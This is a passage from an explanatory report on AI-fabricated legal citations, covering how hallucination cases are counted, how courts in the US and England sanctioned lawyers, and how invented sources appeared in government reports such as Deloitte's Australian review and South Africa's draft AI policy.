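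Charlotin finds American court records easier to get, so coverage of other countries is thinner. In a separate count published in Law360 Canada, Zheng (2026) found 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and March 10, 2026 that flagged at least 211 non-existent cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British entries in October. Lee, a barrister, had known of two or three in February 2025 and had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. The tracker includes suspected and disputed cases, and some entries do not correspond to separate judgments, so adding the national totals together would combine different kinds of counts.

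### Whose filings end up in the record

About six in ten American entries involve people without lawyers. Of the 1,492 that Vaquill counted on October 12, 2026, 885 concerned self-represented litigants and 587 involved a lawyer. About 20 named only others, such as judges, experts and prosecutors. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, an article for Maryland's bar association, gives an earlier breakdown by year:

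| Source of the false material | 2025 | 2026, to July 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented litigants | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Judges | 4 | 4 |
| Experts | 4 | 2 |

Liu and colleagues write that the self-represented share has risen every year, but on Langham's figures the latest rise is slight, from 59% to 61%. In Britain, Lee classes 64% of entries as self-represented, which there includes lawyers acting for themselves, and 18% as lawyers acting for clients. The rest are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that such shares do not show who makes mistakes more often, because nobody knows how many filings each group drafted with AI. The low number of judges may also be misleading, because judges routinely rule on other people's filings, but a judge's own invented citation normally gets into a ruling only if someone challenges the decision.

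Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, has looked most closely at the lawyers. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers the American rulings in Charlotin's database from June 2023 to October 7, 2025. It excludes 160 cases with self-represented litigants and examines 114 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors traced to AI or suspected of coming from it. Pfefferkorn took the lawyers' names and the size of their firms from court orders, dockets and firm websites, but sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone.

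The tally of firms comes to 129, including two government offices, because some cases involved several firms. Lawyers practising alone make up 50.4% of the tally, and firms of two to 25 lawyers another 39.5%. Only eleven firms were larger, two of them with more than 1,000 lawyers. The filings came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%; the rest were in matters such as bankruptcy and probate. Five lawyers appeared more than once, and courts faulted one family lawyer in four cases within 30 days.

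Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case involves a small or solo practice using ChatGPT for a plaintiff. That fairly describes the lawyers in the database, but it does not show that small firms are more careless. Testing that would require knowing what share of court filings they produce, and Pfefferkorn notes that small and solo practices dominate the profession anyway.

There are good reasons to expect that solo lawyers and small firms do err more often. A lawyer working alone has nobody to read the draft, often has little time, and may have a limited research subscription, as Schwartz's firm did in *Mata*. But small firms may also face more scrutiny. A solo lawyer who sues an insurer will often face a firm with the staff to check every citation, while at a large firm a colleague is more likely to catch mistakes first.

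The figures on tools have the same weakness. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases named a tool, with ChatGPT in 18 and Westlaw's products in six. Of the 117 entries that named a tool in Vaquill's later, larger count, about 57 mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may lead because more lawyers use it, or because they find it easier to admit to using it.

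### Why the counts are not an error rate

The number of known cases in a year is the product of three quantities:

$$\text{known cases} = N \times e \times d$$

N is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, e is the share of those that reach the court with a false citation, and d is the share of those errors that end up in a ruling that somebody records. Only the product is visible. An example with made-up numbers shows how it can mislead:

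| | N | e | d | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100,000 | 5% | 4% | 200 |
| Year 2 | 400,000 | 2.5% | 6% | 600 |
| Year 3 | 400,000 | 2.5% | 3% | 300 |

From the first year to the second, the error rate per filing halves, but known cases triple because four times as many people use AI and courts get better at spotting its mistakes. If the detection rate had stayed at 4%, known cases would still have doubled to 400. In the third year, known cases fall by half because judges are less inclined to write about a familiar problem, not because people file more carefully.

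There is some evidence that the number of court filings has grown. A March 2026 working paper by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, summarised in the newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, found that self-represented cases in federal courts have increased since generative AI arrived, and that the parties in them file more documents. Liu and colleagues also expect cheaper drafting to increase the total volume of filings.

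The value of e depends on people as much as on software. It falls when the model improves or when lawyers read the cases. But users may check less as they come to trust a better model, which can leave e unchanged.

The least certain quantity is d. Some errors go unnoticed because the opponent has no lawyer or does not look for them. Misrepresented authorities are the most likely to be missed. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 entries in October, or 42%, included at least one, and the true proportion among all errors is presumably higher. Other errors leave no ruling because the filer withdraws the citation or the parties settle. *Zhang v. Chen* could easily have left no ruling if the mother's side had not asked for costs. But opponents and judges now know what to look for and have software to help them, so d has probably risen since 2023, though nobody has measured by how much.

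*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a guide from Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares some 955 documented American cases of AI hallucinations with the roughly 40 million cases of all kinds filed since January 2023, a rate of one in 41,000. Clio points out that this leaves out every error that nobody caught. The 40 million must also include a great many cases in which nobody used AI or no filing cited a precedent.

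In Liu's experiment, an unchecked GPT-5.1 draft had roughly an even chance of containing a false citation, but only one court case in 41,000 has a recorded one. Lawyers who check their drafts account for part of the gap and undetected errors for another part, but the database doesn't show how much each contributes. This is why people disagree so completely about the same list. Langham calls the problem recurring and systemic, while Charlotin told Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered". Charlotin is right relative to all litigation, but that comparison is of little use to a judge deciding how far to trust a brief drafted with AI.

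A better measurement would check citations directly rather than rely on readers to complain, as has been done in scientific publishing. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Journals' and preprint sites' own checks had caught only a fraction of the errors, which were especially common among small and early-career teams. That makes it somewhat more plausible that Pfefferkorn's small firms really do make more mistakes and are not just easier to catch.

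An audit of American court filings would be harder. The federal system for court documents charges by the page. Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener for nearly 28,000 citations from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and about one in ten was missing. An auditor who relied on that database alone would wrongly flag real citations as fabricated at a higher rate than GPT-5.1 makes up cases.

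## 2025–2026: heavier penalties for lawyers and the division of blame

At the start of 2025, an American lawyer who filed invented cases could usually expect a fine of no more than $5,000. Over the next two years, judges also removed lawyers from cases, suspended them and ended their clients' lawsuits. Fines rose too, but unevenly. The largest total in Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a list of 19 American cases, is the $110,204 that two lawyers had to pay in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in Oregon. The judge fined the lead lawyer $15,500, at $500 for each of 15 invented cases and $1,000 for each of eight false quotations attributed to real authorities, and made both lawyers pay the other side's legal fees. The lead lawyer had earlier deleted the false citations but kept the legal claims they were supposed to support, which the judge called a "coverup."

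### A brief that nearly worked

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025), a California insurance case, the court had appointed a retired judge, Michael Wilner, as special master, an outsider who settles part of a dispute for the judge. He had to decide whether the insurer could keep certain documents secret. His order deals with a ten-page brief that Jacqueline Lacey's lawyers sent him in April 2025. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The brief also attributed to a real decision a long, made-up passage on why an insurer's internal notes are not privileged.

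Wilner wrote that the authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him, so he looked them up to learn more. He had nearly cited them in a judicial order, which he called the "scarier outcome". State Farm could not have warned him, because both sides had filed at the same time.

He emailed Lacey's lawyers about two citations he could not find. They sent a new version of the brief the same day without those two, thanking him for catching errors "inadvertently included", but about half a dozen other errors remained. He learned what had happened only after he ordered a fuller explanation. A lawyer at one firm, Ellis George, had used several AI tools to write an outline and sent it to a second firm, K&L Gates, whose lawyers worked it into the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked it. The K&L Gates lawyers did not know the outline came from AI and had not asked.

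Wilner refused to consider the brief or order any of the disclosure Lacey wanted. He made the two firms pay $31,100, of which $26,100 covered his own work on the false citations and $5,000 went towards State Farm's legal fees. He accepted the lawyers' apologies and believed they would not do it again, so he punished none of them personally. He wanted the payment and the lost motion to deter other lawyers.

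### Removal instead of a fine

That July, Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama concluded that modest fines did not deter lawyers. The case, *Johnson v. Dunn* (N.D. Ala., 2025), was a prisoner's suit against the former head of the state's prisons. The state had hired private lawyers from the firm Butler Snow for the defence. They filed two routine motions with five false citations, which the prisoner's lawyers noticed. Matthew Reeves, a partner at the firm, had asked ChatGPT for cases on two points of procedure and added the results without checking them. He and two colleagues admitted this three days after Manasco demanded an explanation.

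Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to send her order to every client, opposing lawyer and judge in their other pending cases. She imposed no fine, writing that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite." A fine also has little effect when the client knows what happened and keeps the lawyer. The state attorney general's office had told her that the team's leader remained its "counsel of choice."

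These lawyers owned up quickly but were punished more harshly than the lawyers in *Mata*, who had defended their fake cases for ten weeks. However, Manasco decided against suspending them from practice in her district, partly because Butler Snow had paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. That firm found no other fabrications.

Manasco's legal reasoning also went further than Castel's in *Mata*. Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence, and Alabama's rule on candour forbids only knowing falsehoods, so she relied on the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. Castel had relied on lies and conscious avoidance. Manasco held that extreme recklessness was enough, so she did not need proof that anyone had suspected the citations were false.

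Other judges have used the same measures. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* describes a lawyer who had to send her published reprimand to all clients, opponents and judges in her active cases. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs after three filings with fictitious or inaccurate citations. The judge also ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

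### The English list

A court in England and Wales can criticise a lawyer who submits false material in public, make the lawyer pay costs, strike out the case, refer the lawyer to the regulator, start contempt proceedings or send the papers to the police. Sharp (2025), the head of the King's Bench Division, set out these powers in *Ayinde v Haringey* on June 6, 2025. Contempt carries up to two years in prison, and perverting the course of justice, which covers the most serious cases, carries up to life. Contempt requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, so carelessness does not qualify. But Sharp wrote that public criticism alone will rarely be enough, and that judges should usually refer the lawyer to the regulator.

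Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, drafted a claim for a man who wanted Haringey council, in London, to house him while it reviewed his case. She cited five cases that did not exist and wrote that the council had to house him, though the statute only permits it to do so. When the council's solicitor asked about the cases, Forey drafted a reply that called the problem "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain it. She later told a judge that she had copied one of the cases from her own research list and denied using AI. The judge ordered her and the law centre that had hired her to pay the council £2,000 each. She then deleted the list on a senior colleague's advice.

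Sharp concluded that Forey had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and then lied about it in a signed statement, and that either would be contempt. The court still chose not to start contempt proceedings, because Forey was very junior, her regulator was already going to investigate, and the people who trained and supervised her might share the blame. Sharp added that this decision was not a precedent.

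Forey's side argued that the law behind the fake cases was sound, and compared them to a mislabelled tin with the right product inside. The judge rejected this argument, and Wilner and Manasco rejected much the same one in their cases. Manasco gave the best reason, which was that lighter penalties for lawyers who were right by luck would encourage those who already feel sure of their conclusion to skip the checking.

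### What lawyers say when caught

The Fifth Circuit dropped its proposed AI rule in 2024 because it considered the existing rules sufficient. In February 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, it applied those rules to Heather Hersh, who had filed a brief with 16 false quotations and five other misstatements (Elrod, 2026). Almost all the quotations were attributed to real cases, so checking that the cases existed would not have shown that those quotations were false.

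Hersh first said that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges asked which ones, searched the case summaries on the sites she named and found none of the quotations. She then admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not believe her and ordered her to pay $2,500, half of the penalty in *Mata*. They said they would probably have been more lenient if she had been frank. Despite the false quotations, her side had won the appeal six weeks earlier, when the court vacated the sanctions against her colleague that she was challenging.

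Evasion brought a much heavier penalty in *Flycatcher*, the New York trademark case. Steven Feldman represented one of the defendants, Affable Avenue, and a lawyer for another defendant sent him a list of his false citations. Failla recounts in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that Feldman then blamed the loss of a database subscription, asked the other lawyer to check his corrected draft, and falsely claimed to have informed the court. In his written explanation to the judge, he compared himself to the scribes of ancient Assyria and included a new false quotation, which he attributed to *Mata* but which came from an article on a law firm's website. Weeks later he submitted another brief with another invented citation, which he called a clerical error.

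On February 5, 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla struck out Affable's papers and entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defence. In October she ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed the citations. He had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect from him directly, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

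On November 24, 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, who had cited four invented cases in a suit against the city of Cleveland. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that a federal judge had told her to produce the cases or explain why she could not. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing, she offered three other cases and did not admit using AI until the judge asked. He imposed a $7,500 penalty in October 2025, and she had not paid any of it by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

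The invented cases were only part of the reason for Wilson's suspension. The bar association's complaint covered five client matters, and a couple whose roofing dispute she had handled had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. The decision therefore does not show that a lawyer would lose their licence for four fake cases alone. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, came closer to punishing fake cases alone in June 2026, when it barred two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months. One of them had told the judges three times that AI "was not used", then said it was possible. According to Vaquill, the court tied the penalty to this lack of candour.

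Judges clearly punish lying, but honesty doesn't reliably bring a lighter penalty. A lawyer who confesses at once avoids a second offence but may still be punished heavily for the first. Hersh misled the Fifth Circuit and paid $2,500, while the Alabama lawyers told the truth and were removed from the case. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit credited a court-appointed lawyer's prompt and candid answer about three invented quotations, but still removed him and refused to pay him for the appeal.

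### Dividing the blame

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, three lawyers each assumed that another had checked the citations. Reeves added the false ones. William Cranford, who had drafted the motions, signed and filed them, and said that he did not normally check citations that his supervisors added. William Lunsford, who led the team, said that he would not have expected Cranford to check them. Lunsford had not read one of the motions and had only skimmed the other before approving it. Neither Cranford nor Lunsford knew that Reeves had used ChatGPT. Manasco gave all three the same penalty because each had filed, or let others file under his name, statements that he had made no effort to verify.

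She released two colleagues whose names were also on a motion. One, an associate, had received copies of the drafts but had not worked on them, and Cranford had added the other's name by mistake. A name in the signature block was therefore not enough to make someone liable. She faulted Lunsford because he supervised the work, let Cranford use his name and did not ask anyone to check.

By contrast, a November 2026 ruling in Delaware spared local counsel from sanctions. A lawyer from outside a district usually needs the court's permission to appear there, and often has to work with local counsel, a lawyer already admitted in that court. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over false authorities in a brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local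 counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

Cranford had taken full responsibility too, and he had filed one of the motions on the day Reeves returned it. But he had written the first drafts, knew the case well and could have found the problem with a spot check. A local lawyer who sees a finished brief just before the deadline has less chance to catch such a problem. Sparing that lawyer, though, would let lead lawyers protect their local colleagues by sending everything late. In *Couvrette*, the judge had warned the local counsel to take a real part in the case and ordered them to pay when they did not.

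These are some of the ways in which judges have split the penalties, according to the orders themselves, Vaquill, Law360 and UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*:

| Case | Larger share | Smaller share | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (Wyoming, 2025) | Drafter: $3,000 and removal | Two signers who had not read the motions: $1,000 each | – |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* (California, 2025) | Two firms jointly: $31,100 | – | The individual lawyers |
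| *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, 2025) | ChatGPT user, signer and supervisor: reprimand, removal and referral | – | The firm and two colleagues |
| *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (Illinois, 2025) | Firm: $49,500 | One lawyer: $10,000 | – |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–2026) | Lead lawyer: about $96,000 | Local counsel: about $14,000 | – |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (Mississippi, 2026) | Two drafters: $2,500 and $3,500, two-year ban | Two local counsel: $1,000 each and removal | – |
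| Delaware ruling (2026) | Two lawyers: $3,000 sanctions | – | Local counsel |

Lawyers who sign filings are seldom excused because someone else did the research. *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that a judge in Kansas sanctioned several members of one patent team for signing filings that contained fabricated authority. Judges agree less about whether firms share the blame. Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required written permission and full checks for its use. Judge Manasco did not sanction the firm because she saw no bad faith in its own conduct. If the false citations had appeared in a motion covered by Rule 11, the firm would normally have shared responsibility for its lawyers' violations, regardless of its policy.

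The English judges in *Ayinde* also considered whether people other than Forey were to blame. Sharp cleared the law centre's paralegal, who had repeatedly asked Forey for the cases and passed everything to her supervisor. The court referred the supervising solicitor to his regulator. He had read the council's complaint and then approved Forey's evasive reply, asking only that "me" and "I" be changed to "we". Sharp also asked Forey's regulator to look into whoever had supervised her training, and warned heads of chambers and managing partners that future hearings would examine what they had done to prevent such errors.

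In a companion case, Hamad Al-Haroun, who was claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank, did legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor filed it without checking it. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one fake decision carried the name of the judge who was hearing the application. Sharp called it "extraordinary" that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research. The court accepted that neither man had meant to mislead anyone, and referred only the solicitor and his firm.

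### When neither side checks

In most of these cases an opponent, or in *Flycatcher* a co-defendant, found the false citations. That safeguard was missing in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees in which, Vaquill reports, both sides filed invented cases. Each side's out-of-state lawyer had used AI and verified nothing, and neither local counsel had reviewed the filings. The judge blamed "blindly relying on technology" and removed all four lawyers from the case on June 8, 2026. Amir (2026) takes its headline, *'This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario'*, from the judge's description of the situation.

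That left the court to do the checking. Wilner caught the false citations without help because the cases interested him and he looked them up. A judge who found the point obvious might not have bothered. Checking every citation also takes a lot of work. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, an appeal with more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations, the Sixth Circuit judges complained that they had to verify each one individually, according to UIC Law Library. A court that did this for every brief would be doing work that litigants pay lawyers to do.

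*Withers* also helps explain why judges punish local counsel who wrote nothing. On each side, local counsel were the last people who could have read the brief before it reached the court. Checking it with more software would not necessarily have helped. A California lawyer ran his ChatGPT-enhanced drafts through other AI platforms to look for errors, but 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were still false. An appeals court ordered him to pay $10,000 in 2025.

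### People without lawyers

Courts cannot suspend or disbar self-represented litigants, but judges can warn them, make them pay costs or end their cases. Elrod cites a Mississippi case in which the judge ordered a man suing Amazon to pay what the company had spent responding to his fabricated citations. A Nevada judge ended another case partly because the litigant had used invented cases and refused to accept responsibility.

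In one of Sharp's English examples, a woman appealing a tax penalty cited nine invented decisions that she said came from a friend in a solicitor's office. She had not known that free websites publish tribunal decisions, and she asked how the judges could be sure that the tax authority's cases were genuine. In another, the appellants said their "extensive legal network" had supplied the summary of a fake judgment. The judge decided "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" against contempt proceedings because nobody could prove that the appellants had known it was fake.

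The harshest English outcome fell on a solicitor who was appealing against being struck off the roll and cited 25 cases that did not exist. The regulator pointed this out well before the hearing, but he neither withdrew nor explained the citations, and the judge struck out his grounds of appeal. What he knew and how long he persisted seem to have counted for more than the false citations themselves. That is fair to people who do not know that chatbots invent cases, but their opponents still have to pay someone to look for those cases.

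A British tax tribunal tried to help such litigants by suggesting better prompts, like telling the tool not to answer if it is unsure. Sharp doubted that this advice would reduce the risk much, and wrote that the essential safeguard is to check the output against an authoritative source.

### What the client loses

Judges usually try to avoid penalizing clients directly. Manasco did not sanction the former prisons chief, and the federal judge in Cleveland declined to hold Wilson's client in contempt. But clients still suffer when the penalty affects their case. Wilner refused the disclosure Lacey wanted, acknowledging that she would bear the consequences even though she was not at fault. She did not have to pay the bill. In *Couvrette*, the judge permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, and in March 2026 Nebraska's Supreme Court dismissed a divorce appeal over a brief that relied on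 fictitious cases and quotations.

The argument for this is that lawyers fear losing a client's case more than they fear a fine. Wilner had no doubt that it would deter them. But the client loses the most and may not have been able to prevent the error, since a client who reads a brief before it is filed will seldom know whether the cases in it are real.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy would presumably be to sue Feldman for malpractice. To win such a suit, a client generally must prove that a careful lawyer would have obtained a better result, and a client who wins may still not be paid. Wilson's former clients won $625,000, and she still owed it when Ohio suspended her.

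A client who contributes to the misconduct can also face a penalty. In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $5,000 over hallucinated material. It also ordered the lawyer and the client to pay $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal, as NYSBA reports. The client had filed several motions himself, but he was not penalized for the false citations.

### Do penalties deter?

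Other judges agree with Manasco that small fines have failed. In *Whiting*, where two lawyers refused to answer the court's questions about their citations, the Sixth Circuit ordered each to pay $15,000 and wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate." Elrod described the problem as "getting worse—not better." Vaquill's count seems to support them, with American rulings involving lawyers rising from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026.

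A rising total of rulings does not prove that penalties fail, because the total also grows as more lawyers use AI and courts spot more errors. Judges also see only the lawyers whom penalties did not deter, so they would not notice one who read about *Johnson v. Dunn* and then checked every citation. The apparent fall in new rulings during 2026 may not be real, so it does not show that heavier penalties work.

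Repeat offenders are somewhat better evidence because they had already faced a judge. In the Lindell litigation, the lead lawyer and his firm had to pay $3,000 in July 2025 and another $5,000 in May 2026, when the judge noted that they had already been sanctioned for "this exact type of error." In June 2025, a magistrate judge found Hersh reckless in a different case but imposed no payment, trusting that she had learned her lesson. Hersh filed her false quotations a few months later. Pfefferkorn found only five repeat offenders in 114 cases, but many of those lawyers had had little time to reoffend.

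A small fine might not persuade lawyers to check their briefs. Suppose that checking a brief takes two hours of a lawyer's time, worth $600, and that one unchecked brief in a hundred leads to a $5,000 fine. Skipping the check then costs the lawyer an average of $50 in fines. The fine would have to reach $60,000 to match the cost of checking. These figures are made up, but whatever the figures, doubling the chance of getting caught raises the average cost as much as doubling the fine. Removal from the case and a letter to every client add losses beyond the fine.

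Probably few lawyers make such a calculation. Cranford thought he was filing a partner's research, and Reeves broke a firm policy he knew about. Penalties can influence people like them only by changing habits, so that lawyers who sign a filing routinely check a senior colleague's citations. At the hearing, Butler Snow said it needed to make that duty clear to its junior lawyers.

In March 2026, eight months after *Johnson v. Dunn*, the federal court for northern Alabama, Manasco's own district, suspended another lawyer for three months over fabricated citations. It also removed him and his firm from the case and made them pay more than $47,000 in legal fees, according to UIC Law Library. One case cannot show whether fabricated citations became rarer there after *Johnson v. Dunn*. Testing that would require checking every citation in samples of briefs filed before and after July 2025, both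 in that district and in districts with milder penalties.

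## 2025–2026: invented sources in government reports

Between October 2024 and August 2026, false references turned up in at least seven government documents in four countries. The press exposed them in six of the seven cases. Unlike court briefs, most government reports have no opponent who gains from exposing false citations and no lawyer who vouches for the citations by signing.

### Alaska's phone policy and the MAHA report

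In October 2024 Alaska's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, used generative AI to draft a policy on phones in schools. The version on the state's website did not mention AI and cited studies that do not exist, according to Juneau Empire's *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* (2024). Bishop said it was a first draft posted because of a technical error. She reportedly made corrections, but the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records that errors remained in the final resolution. The state education board still told the department to write a policy limiting phones, as Stremple reported in *Alaska joins growing number of states considering crackdown on cellphones in schools* (2024).

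A far more prominent report, "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA), followed in May 2025 from a commission under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary. It criticised the country's food supply, pesticides and prescription drugs. The news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the hundreds of studies it cited did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, named as first author of a study on adolescent anxiety, said she had researched the topic but had not written that paper.

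Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, attributed the errors to "formatting issues" and would not say whether anyone had used AI. The White House replaced all seven references the same day. Kennard and Manto (2025) reported in *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* that five of the replacements were completely different works and two were real studies by the authors originally named. Dyer noted in *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* (2025) that the corrections introduced new errors. Some researchers complained that the report misrepresented studies that do exist. Fortune (2025) reported that Mariana Figueiro told NOTUS her study, which the report cited on children's sleep, was of college students.

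### How Deloitte's references went wrong

The best-documented case is from Australia, where freedom of information requests led to the release of letters between the government and its consultant. In December 2024 the employment department hired Deloitte, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, for about A$440,000. Deloitte was to check whether the computer system used to penalise jobseekers worked as intended and complied with the law.

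A welfare academic spotted errors in the final report, dated July 4, 2025, and on August 22 a journalist sent a list of errors to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The list, which appears in the department's *Documents released under FOI* (2025), included two books that their supposed author, Lisa Burton Crawford, said did not exist, a law journal article that could not be traced, and a real article by Terry Carney cited under the wrong title. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Paoli (2025).

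Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the finance department on September 2. Just before issuing the report, staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool for what the firm called "publishing related tasks". They entered the full list of sources, the draft citations and a style guide, and told the software to complete and format the citations. They also had it shorten a summary of a court case. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

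The instruction to complete the citations probably caused the fabrication, because a model will fill any gap with something that fits the pattern. Crawford had published blog posts with titles similar to those of the invented books, but the report gave the books a publisher and page numbers, which blog posts do not have.

The department had approved one use of AI, a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's code. Deloitte claimed in its letter that it had also told the department what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, replied that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had never mentioned generative AI as the cause. She told the firm to correct its statement and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the contract. The department later confirmed the refund in comments to CFO Dive.

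In an apology dated October 14, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Six weeks earlier it had told the finance department that staff reviewed the AI output in line with the firm's training and policies.

The corrected report disclosed that Deloitte had used the approved tool to analyse code. Chris Rudge, an academic critic of the report, called this a confession and said "the core analysis was done by an AI", according to RealKM (2025). But Deloitte said the false references came from the formatting step, which it said used different tools. The released letters do not mention any errors in the code analysis. Rudge was right that Deloitte should have disclosed its use of AI from the start, but the disclosure does not show that the analysis was wrong.

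### Two reports in Newfoundland

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published its Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools and colleges, in August 2025. *Newfoundland’s 10-year Education Action Plan Cites Sources That Don’t Exist* (Price, 2025) quotes the broadcaster CBC's finding that at least 15 of the plan's citations were to works that do not exist. One was a film called *Schoolyard Games*, a made-up example in a university style guide of how to cite a film (Plagiarism Today, *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources*, 2025).

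VOCM (2025) reported that the education minister, Bernard Davis, did not know how the errors had happened but told reporters AI was "absolutely not" involved. The plan's co-chairs, Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, said the errors must have got in after they submitted their text. "We can only assume that it happened with the government," they told CBC, according to FIPA, a Canadian privacy and information rights group. In November, after a change of government, the education department called the AI-generated references "unacceptable". It had taken the plan offline and hired an editing firm to check every reference, according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*.

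That month the same news outlet, The Independent, found false citations in a second report, a C$1.6 million plan for the province's health workforce (*Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*). Deloitte had written the plan, which had been public since May. Fortune (2025) reported that the plan used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness and credited real researchers with papers they had not worked on. According to CTV News, one invented article purported to compare the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers locally and overseas. Deloitte later admitted that AI had caused the errors. The province asked the firm to review the whole plan, and Deloitte stood by the plan's conclusions.

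### Two cases from 2026

South Africa's draft national AI policy went through Cabinet before it was published on April 10, 2026, according to Nozulela (2026), in *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*. The news outlet News24 then found that some sources in the policy were fictitious. At least 10% of the policy's academic references did not exist, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

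South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the entire draft AI policy on April 26, with more than six weeks of public consultation left. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that he called unverified AI citations the "most plausible explanation" for the fake sources. Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* reports that he also said this was "not a mere technical issue".

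In June 2026, the United States health department under Kennedy rewrote the conditions for teen pregnancy prevention grants to require every recipient to teach "body literacy", which it described as an understanding of how a healthy body works. Its notices cited seven articles in support. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) recounts how a lawyer for two counties and two organisations suing the department looked them up. Two did not exist, and the citations for three others named real authors but gave journals that had never published the articles. The closest real articles did not support the department's claims, and one was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners.

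Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred this from the pattern of errors and made no finding about who had used which tool. On August 19, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred the department from applying the policy until a final ruling. The order did not restore about $67 million in grants the department had already ended, according to Common Dreams.

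| Document | Was it AI? | What happened to the document |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska phone policy (2024) | The department confirmed it | Corrected in part; the board went ahead |
| MAHA report (2025) | The White House would not say | Corrected, with new errors |
| Deloitte report, Australia (2025) | Deloitte admitted it | Corrected; same recommendations |
| Education Accord, Newfoundland (2025) | The minister denied it; the department later admitted it | Taken offline for checking |
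| Deloitte health plan, Newfoundland (2025) | Deloitte admitted it | Sent back to Deloitte for review |
| South African AI policy (2026) | The minister thought it likely | Withdrawn |
| US teen pregnancy grant notices (2026) | The judge inferred it | Blocked until a final ruling |

### "The findings stand"

Unlike Malatsi, most of the others said that the references were wrong but the findings stood. Leavitt said the errors did "not negate the substance" of the MAHA report, according to Food Ingredients First. Davis pointed out that 15 false sources out of 450 was only about 3%. Deloitte also stood by its findings in both countries, and the Australian department kept the recommendations unchanged.

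This can be true when a finding rests on other evidence. Deloitte's Australian team had examined how the computer system worked, and a false footnote about the rule of law does not change what the code does. If the Education Accord recommends something because teachers and parents asked for it, removing a journal article from the references may not weaken the recommendation much. It can also be true when a garbled reference is to a real source, because correcting the details leaves the claim as well supported as before.

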